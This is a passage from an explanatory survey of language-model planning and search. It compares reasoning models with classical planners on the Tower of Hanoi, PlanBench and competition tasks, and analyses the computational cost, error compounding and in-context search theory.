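The errors weren't entirely independent. One move needed 18 votes because the model kept misreading the position. Peg C held a stack with disk 14 at the bottom and disk 2 at the top, but in both wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print, the model thought disk 14 was on top and tried to put disk 13 on it.

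The error rate per move stayed about the same as the number of disks increased. This is hard to reconcile with Dellibarda Varela and colleagues' explanation that models fail on larger puzzles because the positions are structurally more complex. Their version also broke the task into short requests, but it didn't use voting. A model given only a position from the middle of the puzzle also has to work out which way to continue, whereas in MAKER the previous move and the rule determine this.

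The run used far more computation than the task required. Voting with a margin of three takes at least three votes per move, which means more than 3.1 million model calls. The shortest answer in the first round of voting was 256 tokens long, so the run probably generated at least 800 million tokens, compared with about 10 million for a bare list of moves. A conventional program could generate the same moves in about a second. Meyerson and colleagues estimate that using GPT-4.1-mini saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models they considered.

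By their formula, the expected cost grows only slightly faster than the number of moves if each call makes one move. But it grows exponentially with the number of moves per call, because the votes have to match exactly and longer answers rarely do.

In MAKER, a program divides up the work and counts the votes, so the result doesn't show that a model can carry out a million steps in its own text. Voting also might not help with search. It works only if the right answer is more likely than any wrong one, and at a difficult branch a model may consistently choose a dead end.

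### Tests from 2026

*LEAD* (2026) puts the solution strategy for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping in the prompt, then compares one long piece of reasoning with isolated single steps. The model must write both its move and the resulting state, which helps distinguish a bad choice of move from a mistake in updating the state.

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the tests to nine puzzles and newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. It still finds that puzzle complexity limits performance. These models are no longer the strongest, and the eight-disk threshold comes from models of early 2025, so neither result establishes where the best current models would fail.

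### Inability, budget or faulty design

The failures in the Apple experiments had several causes:

| Puzzle | Most likely cause | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| River Crossing, six or more pairs | Faulty test design | No solution with a boat for three |
| Tower of Hanoi, 13 or more disks | Token budget | One list exceeds 64,000 tokens |
| Tower of Hanoi, 12 disks | Unreliable execution, perhaps also budget | Early errors, and room for only one full list |
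| Tower of Hanoi, 8 to 11 disks | Unreliable execution | Early errors, although the list fits |
| River Crossing, three pairs | Failure to search | Short solution, at most 128 states |
| Checker Jumping, four of each color | Failure to search | Short solution, at most 630 states |

The models could not reliably solve the longer Hanoi puzzles in a single answer, but MAKER shows that even a small model can make the individual moves, and that enough extra computation can correct its errors. The failure is closer to inefficiency than to a complete inability to follow the rule.

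Failures on the two small search puzzles are better evidence that the models concerned couldn't solve them. Shojaee and colleagues found that more attempts didn't help either reasoning or non-reasoning models on the hardest puzzles, though they averaged this result over all four kinds of puzzle. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded with a two-person boat, which suggests that the failure on three pairs was a weakness of particular models, not of transformers in general.

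## Planning competition tasks against classical planners

Most planning problems, unlike the Tower of Hanoi, have no rule for choosing every move, so a general-purpose program has to search for a solution. Developers have entered such programs in the International Planning Competition since 1998. Its tasks allow a direct comparison with language models because both kinds of solver receive the same formal description and an ordinary program can check their plans.

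### A delivery as a planning task

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) uses a delivery as its example. A truck and a package are in Paris, and the package has to get to London. Planning researchers describe such tasks in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A domain file defines the types of objects, the facts that can hold and the available actions. A second file lists the particular objects, the facts at the start and the goal. A plan is a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, in this case loading the package, driving to London and unloading it.

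Each action requires certain facts, adds some and deletes others. The table shows the drive action with ordinary names and with random ones.

| | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Action | drive truck paris london | qev k7 m2 m9 |
| Requires | at truck paris, connected paris london | zot k7 m2, wib m2 m9 |
| Adds | at truck london | zot k7 m9 |
| Deletes | at truck paris | zot k7 m2 |

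A classical planner is a search program that accepts any task in this language. The delivery has only six states, since the truck can be in either city and the package can be in either city or in the truck. With ten cities and ten packages there are about 259 billion states, so the planner needs a heuristic.

Many planners calculate a heuristic, an estimate of how many actions remain, from an easier version of the task in which actions never delete facts. In that version, a truck that drives from Paris to London is then in both cities. Delivering a package takes three actions (loading, driving and unloading), and the heuristic correctly gives three. With two packages, a simple form of this heuristic adds the estimates for each and gets six, although five actions are enough because the packages can share the drive. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become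 Hard for LLMs*, found that this heuristic ranks tasks in nearly the same order as the length of their shortest plans. The average rank correlation was 0.93 across three domains, on tasks that take at most 12 steps.

Renaming the symbols doesn't affect any of these calculations. But a language model is trained on many texts in which people load a truck before driving it, and it may rely on the familiar words. If it solves fewer tasks after the renaming, the original names were helping. The drop doesn't show whether the model can't search or has trouble keeping track of facts with meaningless names.

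### The argument that language models can't plan

Starting in 2022, Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University tested language models on PlanBench, the group's own set of planning tasks. Its fullest argument is in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024).

Kambhampati and colleagues based their argument on the fixed amount of time a model takes to produce each token. No program can decide within a fixed time whether an arbitrary statement follows from a set of axioms, yet a model answers a yes-or-no question just as quickly however hard the question is, so it can't be working out the answer in general. They proposed that models instead do approximate retrieval, recalling plans similar to those in their training data.

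The experiments fitted this explanation. Only about 12% of GPT-4's plans could be executed and reached the goal. In the block-stacking puzzle Blocksworld, GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 problems, but only one of 600 when the same problems used misleading names. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports that giving GPT-4 the translation back to the ordinary names raised its score to only 10%. This is stronger evidence than the renaming alone, because the model could have translated each problem into a familiar one.

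Kambhampati and colleagues also explained why other researchers had found that models could plan. Planning requires knowledge of the actions and the ability to combine them so that no action undoes what another one needs. A model can write a sensible outline for a wedding using only its knowledge of the actions, and nobody executes it step by step to find the conflicts. When Kambhampati and colleagues removed such conflicts from their tasks, the models did better.

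Models also couldn't fix their plans by checking them. Checking may not help a model that recalls both its solutions and its verdicts instead of working them out, even though checking a solution is usually easier than finding one. In a graph-coloring experiment, GPT-4 did worse when it criticized and revised its own answers, because it failed to recognize correct answers and replaced them with wrong ones.

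Kambhampati and colleagues therefore recommended LLM-Modulo, in which the model proposes a plan, outside programs check it, and the model tries again using their feedback. The whole system is sound if the checkers are sound, but it is complete only if the model eventually proposes a valid plan for every solvable task.

The argument that a model can't plan because it spends a fixed time on each token holds only within a single pass. Kambhampati and colleagues anticipated the reply that a model can write out its steps, and said that step-by-step prompting changes the original question. It does, but that doesn't show that a model can't plan in its own text. Their other arguments relied on how particular models performed, so better models could overturn them.

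### OpenAI's o1 on PlanBench

The first serious challenge came in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini. Valmeekam and colleagues tested both within a week, and *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests a month later. The table gives results for prompts without a worked example.

| Tasks | Best earlier model | o1-mini | o1-preview | Average time, o1-preview |
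|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 Blocksworld | 62.6% | 56.6% | 97.8% | 40 seconds |
| The same, misleading names | 0.8% | 19.1% | 52.8% | 83 seconds |
| The same, random names | 0% | 3.5% | 37.3% | 111 seconds |
| 200 Logistics | not given | not tested | 94% | 84 seconds |
| The same, random names | not given | not tested | 52% | 167 seconds |

Fast Downward, a widely used classical planner, solved every task, taking 0.12 to 0.13 seconds on average on a personal computer. The first paper gives 0.265 seconds for Blocksworld. According to Valmeekam and colleagues' figures, o1-preview took about 340 to 1,300 times as long, a difference of two to three orders of magnitude, though they describe Fast Downward as many orders of magnitude faster.

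At the prices of the time, o1-preview cost about 42 cents per task ($42.12 per 100 tasks). The cost per task was about 4 cents for o1-mini, 2 cents for GPT-4, less than half a cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and practically nothing for Fast Downward.

These tasks were small, with at most five blocks and 16 steps. On 110 larger Blocksworld problems, which took 20 to 40 steps, o1-preview's success rate fell to 23.6%.

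Valmeekam and colleagues also gave o1-preview 100 Blocksworld tasks with goals that an exhaustive search would show to be impossible. The model correctly called 27 impossible, gave an empty plan for 19, and wrote a full plan for the other 54. With random names, it identified 16% of the impossible tasks and wrongly declared 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible, so its verdicts evidently didn't come from a complete search.

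The researchers now called o1 an approximate reasoner rather than a retriever, and they objected mainly to its cost and to the lack of any guarantee that its plans were correct.

### Adding a checker to o1

Valmeekam and colleagues then put o1-preview in an LLM-Modulo loop for up to ten rounds. The costs per solved task below are calculated from their totals.

| Tasks | Alone | Cost per solved task | With a checker | Cost per solved task |
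|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 large Blocksworld | 23.6% | $2.00 | 98.2% | $1.29 |
| 55 Sokoban | 12.7% | $6.13 | 43.6% | $8.47 |
| 50 graph coloring | 64% | $0.83 | 94% | $1.19 |

On Blocksworld, the loop cost more in total but less per problem solved. The feedback itself probably helped. Even eight independent attempts, each with a 23.6% success rate, would solve at most 88% of the problems, and the loop reached its higher final score within seven rounds. On Sokoban, the same calculation gives a maximum of 66%, so repeated attempts alone could explain the improvement.

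A small, cheaper non-reasoning model can sometimes do as well when paired with a checker. On a set of calendar-scheduling problems, GPT-4o-mini solved 97% for $2.48 with up to 50 rounds of checking, while o1-mini solved 94% for $2.70.

The next reasoning models still solved fewer problems than the planners. Goebel and Zips (2025), in *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, tested nine models on 93 problems from past competitions. The full version of o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking did best. Each solved 63.4% of the problems, in an average of 141 and 113 seconds respectively. Fast Downward, with a limit of 600 seconds, solved all but two. The models did well on problems involving blocks and elevators, but badly when a robot had to mix drinks or tidy a house, where objects get in each other's way and the robot can hold only a few at a time.

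### 360 new competition tasks

Corrêa and colleagues used much harder tasks. They took eight domains from the 2023 competition and generated 45 new tasks for each, so that no model could have seen them in training. Some Blocksworld tasks have 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. The researchers first released results in November 2025 and added newer models in 2026.

Each model had one attempt per task and could not use tools. The prompt contained the two PDDL files, a worked example from each of two other domains, and a list of common mistakes. A standard program called VAL checked the plans, and any valid plan counted, however long.

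The three planners ran on one processor core, with 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. LAMA is a common baseline. DecStar won the 2023 competition's track for finding plans quickly, and Scorpion Maidu won the track for finding good plans without having to prove them optimal. The numbers in brackets are for tasks with every name replaced by a random string, which doesn't change how many tasks the planners solve.

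| Domain | LAMA | DecStar | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 28 | 26 | 29 | 21 (12) | 34 (31) |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches) | 18 | 31 | 23 | 38 (33) | 44 (40) |
| Floortile (painting a floor) | 10 | 10 | 21 | 10 (3) | 25 (18) |
| Miconic (running an elevator) | 45 | 45 | 45 | 35 (28) | 36 (35) |
| Rovers (planetary exploration) | 34 | 28 | 31 | 14 (10) | 16 (15) |
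| Sokoban | 21 | 17 | 22 | 15 (7) | 15 (14) |
| Spanner (tightening nuts) | 15 | 38 | 30 | 45 (38) | 45 (44) |
| Transport | 33 | 32 | 33 | 27 (21) | 30 (34) |
| Total of 360 | 204 | 227 | 234 | 205 (152) | 245 (231) |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than any single planner, and GPT-5 solved about as many as the planner LAMA. GPT-3.5 had solved none, and GPT-4.1 had solved only 20, all of them tasks with ordinary names. These results show that language models can produce valid plans on their own, even for long tasks with unfamiliar names, and so refute the general claim that they can't.

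The claim that Gemini is the better planner is less secure. It solved 11 more tasks than Scorpion Maidu overall. Differences of a few tasks may be chance, since Gemini solved four more Transport tasks with random names than with ordinary ones. Its whole lead also comes from two domains, Childsnack and Spanner. On the other six, Scorpion Maidu solved 181 tasks and Gemini 156. Running all three classical planners on every task would solve at least 253 tasks, more than Gemini did, in at most 90 minutes of processor time per task.

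The strengths of the two methods are also complementary. Gemini and Scorpion Maidu together would solve at least 279 tasks.

### Search, or a recipe for the domain

A solver may not need to search if it has a general method for the domain. In Blocksworld, it can put every block on the table and then build the goal stacks from the bottom up. This always works, though the plan may be longer than necessary. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini's reasoning and found that the model often used this method.

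Spanner also has a simple strategy. The worker walks down a one-way path to a gate, and each spanner along the way can tighten only one nut, so the worker should pick up every spanner before reaching the gate. This domain is difficult for planners whose heuristic ignores deletions. Under that heuristic, a spanner remains usable after tightening a nut, so one seems to be enough for all the nuts. The planner can then waste a lot of time on states where the worker has already walked past spanners it needs. Childsnack is similarly repetitive, since the solver makes sandwiches, carries them to a table and serves them.

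Gemini's largest advantages over Scorpion Maidu were in these two domains, which suggests that its lead came from using recipes rather than from better search. Sokoban is a better test of search because it has no simple recipe. Gemini solved 15 Sokoban tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 22. Some of these tasks have dozens of boxes, compared with two in the levels used to train small models to write out their searches.

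Recipes don't explain all of the results. Carrying passengers one at a time in the elevator solves any Miconic task, yet Gemini failed nine that every planner solved. Miconic tasks have up to 470 passengers, and LAMA's longest plan for one has 1,438 steps, so Gemini may have had a correct method but made a mistake while writing out the plan, as models did in the Tower of Hanoi. Rovers also has plans of more than 1,000 steps, so losses in these two domains are weak evidence of poor search.

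Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, provide more direct evidence that models use recipes. They gave Gemini 3 Pro Blocksworld tasks in which each tower contains at most one block that the goal mentions, which makes the length of the shortest plan easy to calculate. Removing each block above a goal block takes two actions, and stacking each goal block takes two more, except for the one at the bottom of the new stack. In one task, b3 must go on b16, with seven blocks above b3 and three above b16, so the shortest plan has 2 × (7 + 3) + 2 = 22 actions.

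When Gemini succeeded on these tasks, it wrote about 47 tokens of reasoning per step of the shortest plan, regardless of the plan's length. A search that tried many alternatives would probably need more tokens per step as the plan grew. Summaries of Gemini's reasoning also show it listing the blocks above each target and then removing them in order. Tracing a tower from bottom to top involves no alternatives or backtracking, so it isn't explicit search, although Bohnet and colleagues describe it as running a search algorithm in the model's own text.

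The recipe worked less well on tasks with two target blocks in each tower, where the best plan moves some blocks directly to the new stack while clearing others. Gemini still produced valid plans about as often, for 18 of 50 tasks compared with 14 of 43 before. But only 10% of its answers were the shortest valid plan, down from 21%, and its valid plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary.

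Language models can also write a general method for solving a domain's problems as a program. *GenePlan* (2026) used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to develop one such program for each domain. On a scale where 1 means matching the best plan, the programs averaged 0.91 and Fast Downward averaged 0.93. The models were much worse at writing working programs when the names were removed from the PDDL, so they apparently relied on the names to find the method.

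Models may be better at carrying out actions than at exploring what is possible. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested openly available models with up to 27 billion parameters on eight types of question about planning tasks. Larger models and longer reasoning improved answers about which actions are allowed and what they change, but hardly helped with questions about whether a fact can ever become true or which facts must be true at some point in every plan. Following a recipe mostly requires the first kind of knowledge, while answering the second kind of question often requires reasoning about many possible plans.

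Huang and colleagues also had the models keep files listing the frontier, the visited states, the dead ends and the possible answers. Seven of the eight models with a working setup were no more accurate overall than with ordinary written reasoning, so poor record-keeping was probably not their only problem. But these models are much smaller than Gemini 3.1 Pro, and they had to maintain the files themselves, so they could have made mistakes in them.

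### How much the names still matter

Replacing the names with random strings had a modest effect on the newest models that Corrêa and colleagues tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 5.7% fewer tasks, compared with 25.9% fewer for GPT-5 and 40.8% fewer for DeepSeek-R1. Gemini also wrote much more reasoning when the names were random, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens, so the drop in solved tasks doesn't measure the full effect of the renaming.

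A model can sometimes recognize a domain even when its names are replaced with random ones. In its reasoning, Gemini regularly identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from the structure of their rules, but never the other four domains. With random names it solved seven fewer tasks in each group, dropping from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognized and from 141 to 134 in the others. Its success with random names therefore can't depend entirely on recognizing familiar puzzles. It could still have worked out a recipe from the rules, since renaming doesn't remove regularities such as the one-way path in Spanner.

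Debnath and colleagues replaced names more gradually, testing Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model, on 40 Blocksworld tasks. It solved 67.5% of the tasks with no names replaced, 47.5% with half replaced and 40% with all replaced. The model never refused to answer, but with names replaced it wrote more malformed actions and more actions that the rules didn't allow at that point. In this experiment, renaming interfered with applying the rules, which a model has to do whether it searches or follows a recipe.

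Names chosen to mislead reduce planning success more than random ones do. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) trained a small language model to invent names that make a reasoning model fail. The small model was rewarded when the reasoning model's plan was wrong, with an extra reward for names far in meaning from the originals. These names cut planning success by more than 70%, even on fairly easy tasks and with methods designed to make planning more reliable.

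Random strings remove helpful associations, whereas misleading names add harmful ones, such as an action called "lift" that puts a block down. The models' failure with misleading names shows that their planning still depends on vocabulary, unlike a classical planner's. It doesn't show that they can't plan, since people would probably find such a task harder too.

### Cost and guarantees

The planners in the 360-task comparison typically solved a task within seconds on one processor core. The language models need clusters of graphics processors, and DeepSeek-R1 requires more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory, over 125 times a planner's memory limit. Corrêa and colleagues conclude that language models use orders of magnitude more energy and time than the planners, even when they solve as many tasks.

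A comparison at equal computation would therefore give the planners far more than 30 minutes and 8 GiB. How much this would help is uncertain, because the number of states can grow exponentially with the size of a task, and a planner with a thousand times the resources may solve only slightly larger ones. Extra time would help least in domains such as Spanner, where a misleading heuristic is the problem. (Language models can also write better heuristics for planners, an arrangement covered in the next section.)

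A validator such as VAL can reject a language model's invalid plans, which makes the output sound, but it can't make the model complete. If the model finds no valid plan, the user doesn't know whether the task has one. A classical planner can be complete, although the planners tested here also left many tasks unsolved within their time and memory limits.

Planners have a clear advantage when the task is to find a shortest plan. A* can guarantee that no shorter plan exists, while a language model may find a shortest plan without being able to prove it. Bohnet and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro produced many shortest plans for tasks on which A* failed, but A* had only 60 seconds per task. They could confirm that Gemini's plans were the shortest only because they had designed most of the tasks so that a simple formula gives the length of the shortest plan.

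## What a written search step costs

Language models that rival classical planners use more computation, and much of the difference comes from how much each step takes. The estimate below uses round numbers for illustration and doesn't describe any particular model.

### Operations per state

A language model does about two arithmetic operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, for each parameter it uses. Many large models use only some of their parameters, called the active parameters, for any one token. A model with 30 billion active parameters needs about 6 × 10¹⁰ operations per token, so writing an expansion in 30 tokens takes about 1.8 × 10¹² operations.

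A program needs perhaps 10³ to 10⁴ operations to generate a state and check whether it is new. Running times in *Thought of Search* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2024) support this range. In one version of the paper, the breadth-first search programs took 1.92 to 6.83 seconds for all 1,362 Game of 24 puzzles and explored about 1.7 million states. That is 2,600 to 9,300 clock cycles per state on the 2.3 GHz processor used, assuming the program ran on one core. The code was ordinary Python, and a compiled program would need fewer cycles.

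Real reasoning traces use far more than 30 tokens per state. On hard Go problems, for example, DeepSeek-R1 wrote 691 tokens per node in its search tree. The table applies both figures to the 30-billion-parameter model.

| Tokens per state | Operations per state | Ratio to a program using 10⁴ | Ratio to a program using 10³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.8 × 10¹² | 180 million | 1.8 billion |
| 691 | 4.1 × 10¹³ | 4.1 billion | 41 billion |

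A small model with a terse notation uses much less computation. Searchformer, the 45-million-parameter model trained on A* logs, writes about five tokens per log entry, which takes roughly 4.5 × 10⁸ operations. That is still at least 45,000 times as many as a program uses for the same step.

The gap is smaller in seconds, because graphics processors do far more arithmetic per second than a CPU core. At 100 tokens per second, a model takes 0.3 seconds to write a 30-token expansion. The fastest Blocksworld program in *Thought of Search* took about 11 millionths of a second per expansion, so the model would be about 27,000 times slower.

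Separate calls to a large model are slower still. Katz and colleagues estimate that calling GPT-4 for every state expanded or generated in their 502 small Blocksworld problems would take about 14 days and cost over $1,000. The fastest program solved all of them in 0.56 seconds.

### How much guidance would have to save

A model that chooses states well can make up for using more operations per state by visiting fewer states. In the 30-token case, it uses at least 180 million times as many operations per state as a dedicated algorithm, so it must reduce the number of states by the same factor to break even. The Game of 24 has at most 4,573 states, so no guidance could achieve that reduction there.

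The number of states grows exponentially with depth, so a model can save more on deeper problems. Suppose every state has ten successors and the program has no heuristic. The program then needs about 10^d states to find a solution d moves deep, while a model with perfect judgment writes only d. At nine moves, the model saves a factor of 111 million, slightly too little to match the slower program. It breaks even with that program at ten moves, where it saves a factor of a billion, and with the faster one at eleven. If each state takes 691 tokens instead of 30, both break-even points are only one move deeper.

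Imperfect judgment makes a much bigger difference. If the model has to follow three of the ten successors at every state, it matches the slower program's operation count at a depth of 16 moves instead of ten. At that depth it would have to write 3¹⁶, or 43 million, states, which would take about 1.3 billion tokens. In-context search can therefore match even the slower program in operations, at the lengths models can write, only if the model rarely takes a wrong branch.

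The search program may also use a heuristic. This adds computation per state, so the model can match the program's total computation with a smaller reduction in the number of states searched. But the heuristic also reduces the number of states the program searches, which leaves fewer for the model to avoid.

Counting operations can also make the program look better than measuring time would. A 100,000-token trace takes at least 6 × 10¹⁵ operations, enough for the slower program to examine 600 billion states. That is more than twice the number of states in the delivery problem with ten cities and ten packages. But one 2.3 GHz core would need about 30 days to examine all 600 billion, while a model writing 100 tokens per second would finish its trace in 17 minutes.

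### The growing cost of a long trace

The figure of two operations per parameter leaves out attention, which costs more for later tokens because each one draws on all the tokens before it. For one new token, attention in a standard transformer takes roughly

4 × (number of layers) × (width) × (number of tokens so far)

operations, where the width is how many numbers the network stores for each token in a layer. The 4 stands for a multiplication and an addition to compare two positions, and another of each to combine their information.

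A model with 60 layers and a width of 6,656 has about 32 billion parameters. After about 40,000 tokens, attention doubles the number of operations the model needs per token. Over a whole trace, attention takes about 13% as many operations as the rest of the model at 10,000 tokens, about 125% as many at 100,000, and more than twelve times as many at a million. Many recent models use forms of attention that need fewer operations, so these numbers are closer to an upper limit.

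A search program avoids this problem because it can look up a state in a table in about the same time however many states it has stored. A model also has to write a lot of text to keep its frontier list up to date. If every state has two successors, the frontier grows by one with each expansion. Rewriting it after each of 1,000 expansions, at five tokens per state, would take about 2.5 million tokens, compared with 30,000 for the expansions themselves.

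### How errors compound

Suppose a model gets each step right 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent. The chance that 1,000 steps are all correct is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 10,000 steps, it is about one in 22,000. To have a 99% chance of getting 1,000 steps right, the model would need an error rate of about one in 100,000 steps.

A search can still succeed after some errors, though. If the model miscopies a state in a branch that has no solution, the error may not affect the result. If only errors on a 20-step solution path mattered, the chance of success would be 98%, even if the model wrote hundreds of other steps.

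Two kinds of error in other branches can still ruin the search. An illegal move may create a false route to the goal, though checking the final answer would catch this. The model may also wrongly reject the only branch that contains a solution, and it would then have no sign that it should go back.

### Retrying with the failures in view

Errors add fewer steps if the model can find and correct them. Suppose a solution has 50 steps and the model chooses each one correctly 90% of the time. An independent attempt succeeds with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so the model needs about 194 attempts on average, or 9,700 steps if it finishes every attempt. If it noticed each wrong step immediately and went back to retry it, it would need an average of 50/0.9, or about 56 steps.

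A reasoning model usually falls somewhere in between, since it can see its failed attempts but has to work out where they went wrong. *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, by Wolf, Wies and Shashua (July 2026), analyzes this case mathematically. Their model has three parts:

- The prior is the probability the language model initially gives to each possible next step. It gives the correct next steps a total probability of at least γ at every point on a correct path.
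- Reflection happens after a failed attempt, when the model flags one step as wrong. It finds the earliest wrong step with probability at least p, once that mistake has appeared in m failed attempts.
- Reweighting makes the flagged step less likely in later attempts. Each flag multiplies its weight, relative to the alternatives, by e^(−η), so a larger η means a stronger response.

Suppose each step has one wrong alternative with a probability of 10%, and a flag divides that alternative's weight by nine. One flag reduces the probability to about 1.2%, and a second reduces it to about 0.14%. The table is based on the assumption that each failed attempt correctly flags its earliest error and that the flags are spread evenly over the steps.

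| Steps in the solution | Independent attempts, on average | Failed attempts for two flags per step | Chance that the next attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 194 | 100 | 93% |
| 100 | 37,600 | 200 | 87% |
| 200 | 1.4 billion | 400 | 76% |

The number of independent attempts grows exponentially with the length of the solution, while the number of flags grows in proportion to it. Wolf and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. For a problem with one solution of at most n steps and at most W possible next steps at each point, the model finds the solution with probability at least 1 − δ within

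Õ(nWm + (nW/(pη)) × log(1/γ) + (1/p²) × log(1/δ))

attempts, where Õ means that the formula leaves out constants and smaller logarithmic factors. This number is polynomial in n, meaning that it grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

The proof works because an attempt can first leave the correct path in at most nW places. After about (1/η) × log(1/γ) flags on a wrong turn, the model almost never takes it again. Dividing by p allows for reflections that miss the earliest error.

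### Why late detection doesn't help

Flagging the earliest error in an attempt rules out everything that follows from it, but flagging a step near the end rules out very little. Wolf and colleagues consider a model that flags only steps in the second half of its attempts until it has eliminated every wrong step there. If every wrong path in the first half keeps branching at least two ways, the chance of a correct first step stays the same for the first 2^(n/2) attempts at an n-step problem, or more than 33 million attempts when n is 50. In-context search then has no asymptotic advantage over independent attempts, because it doesn't slow the exponential growth in the number of attempts needed as problems get longer.

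This resembles the initial-commitment problem of depth-first search.

Small delays in flagging errors are tolerable. If the model flags errors up to D steps late and has W choices per step, the main term in the bound grows by a factor of 1 + W + W² + … + W^D, which is 121 for three choices and a delay of up to four steps. Occasionally flagging a correct step does less harm, as long as the number of false flags per step is limited. Praising steps is riskier, because making a wrong step more likely always lowers the chance of success.

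The theorem counts attempts, and each attempt uses many tokens. At 30 tokens per step, 100 failed attempts in the 50-step example would take 150,000 tokens, and 400 failed attempts in the 200-step example would take 2.4 million. All of these tokens have to stay in the context window. Resuming from a correct point partway through an attempt would avoid much of this text.

### Do real models meet the conditions?

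The most demanding assumption is probably that the model learns to find its earliest mistake. Wolf and colleagues tested this by giving Qwen3-4B-Instruct arithmetic and equation-solving traces with one inserted error. The model often identified the exact step where the error occurred, but occasionally chose a later one. This task is easier than finding an error in a search, because each line is either a correct or an incorrect calculation. In a search, a legal move can be the mistake, and the model may have to explore a long way to find that out.

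The theory also assumes that a model never resumes from a point it has already rejected. The smaller models often did so in their failed attempts at AIME 2025. Even a 14-billion-parameter model did so in 28% of its failed attempts when it chose tokens with some randomness, and in 44% when it always chose the most probable token.

Using two small models derived from DeepSeek-R1, Wolf and colleagues also cut off AIME reasoning traces at intervals of about 1,000 tokens and had the model answer 100 times from each point. In successful traces, the share of correct answers generally rose in several stages, with some reversals. In failed traces, it stayed low and fluctuated. Most self-corrections made little difference to the chance of success, some reduced it, and a few raised it a great deal.

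These results are consistent with the theory but don't test its central mechanism. The share of correct answers would also rise if a model were working through a solution without searching. A more direct test would measure whether a step becomes less likely after the model flags it. Simulated searches showed the predicted difference between early and late detection, but Wolf and colleagues had programmed the flags and the reweighting into the simulations.

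The theory may still help explain why comparisons between successive and independent attempts give conflicting results. Seeing an earlier failure helps a model that can tell where it first went wrong, but a model that repeats the same mistake would do better to start again without seeing its previous answer.

### Calling the model at every node

External search prevents some of these errors by having a program keep the record, but it still runs the model at every node, and each call has to include the problem and the current state. Katz and colleagues assume 500 tokens of input and 50 of output per call. Reading a token takes about as much arithmetic as writing one, so a call to the 30-billion-parameter model would take about 3.3 × 10¹³ operations. That is 18 times as many as the 30-token expansion, although storing the results for a repeated prompt can avoid some of this computation.

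*Deliberate Reasoning in Language Models as Structure-Aware Planning* (2024) compares methods on school mathematics problems with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Its usage figures appear to be tokens per problem. One chain of thought used 170 and reached 76.9% accuracy, a vote among 32 chains used 5,200 and reached 87.3%, and Tree of Thoughts used 10,800 and reached 83.0%. On these problems, voting was therefore more accurate than Tree of Thoughts with about half the tokens. The paper's own search method used 12,400 and reached 92.6%.

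*Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* uses the model's own next-step probabilities as its heuristic, so it needs no separate evaluation calls. It divides each state's depth by the probability of the path to it, and expands the state with the lowest ratio first. The number of expansions is then at most the lowest ratio of any solution in the tree. With the same limit on model calls, this method solved 70.4% of a set of logic problems, compared with 49.0% for depth-first search.

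For the 50-step solution with a 90% chance at each step, that limit is 50/0.9⁵⁰, or about 9,700 expansions, the same as the number of steps in 194 independent attempts of 50 steps each. The search never exceeds this limit and may finish much sooner, but the limit still grows exponentially with the length of the solution. Avoiding that growth requires information about which branches are wrong, beyond the model's initial probabilities.

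### Writing the search program once

Katz and colleagues' method, Thought of Search, makes no model calls during the search. As in the Game of 24, they had GPT-4 write the two functions that an ordinary search program needs, and a person pointed out any mistakes. The table compares the number of model calls for four complete sets of problems.

| Method | Game of 24 (1,362) | Crosswords (20) | Blocksworld (502) | Logic (4,000) |
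|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 1,362 | 20 | 502 | 4,000 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 102,000 | 5,000 | 201,000 | 600,000 |
| Thought of Search | 2.2 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 2.6 |

The figures for Thought of Search are averages over five trials, and its programs solved every solvable problem. The other figures are projections that assume the same breadth and depth limits for every method that uses such limits. These limits allow Tree of Thoughts 75 calls per Game of 24 puzzle.

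Calling the model reduced the number of states explored in the Game of 24, but it doesn't always do so. In the projections for Blocksworld, Tree of Thoughts could explore 194% as many states as exist, compared with 125% for the program. Its figure can exceed 100% because it may reach the same state repeatedly.

The comparison favors Thought of Search in some ways. For the crosswords, Katz and colleagues supplied ten possible answers to each clue, always including the correct one, whereas Tree of Thoughts had to generate its own answers. The problems were also small enough to search without a heuristic.

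Writing the program takes little computation. If the prompts and code came to 2,000 tokens, the 30-billion-parameter model would need 1.2 × 10¹⁴ operations, about as many as it needs to write 67 expansions of 30 tokens each. After that, each new problem only requires running the program.

*Automating Thought of Search* (Cao, Katz and colleagues, 2026) replaced the person's feedback with automatic tests. Some tests check known answers, such as that [24, 1] is not yet a solution in the Game of 24. Others check a simple rule, such as that every move must leave one fewer number. With these tests, GPT-4o needed an average of 2.0 to 5.8 calls, depending on the type of problem. The final programs solved all the test problems in four domains and an average of 93% in Sokoban.

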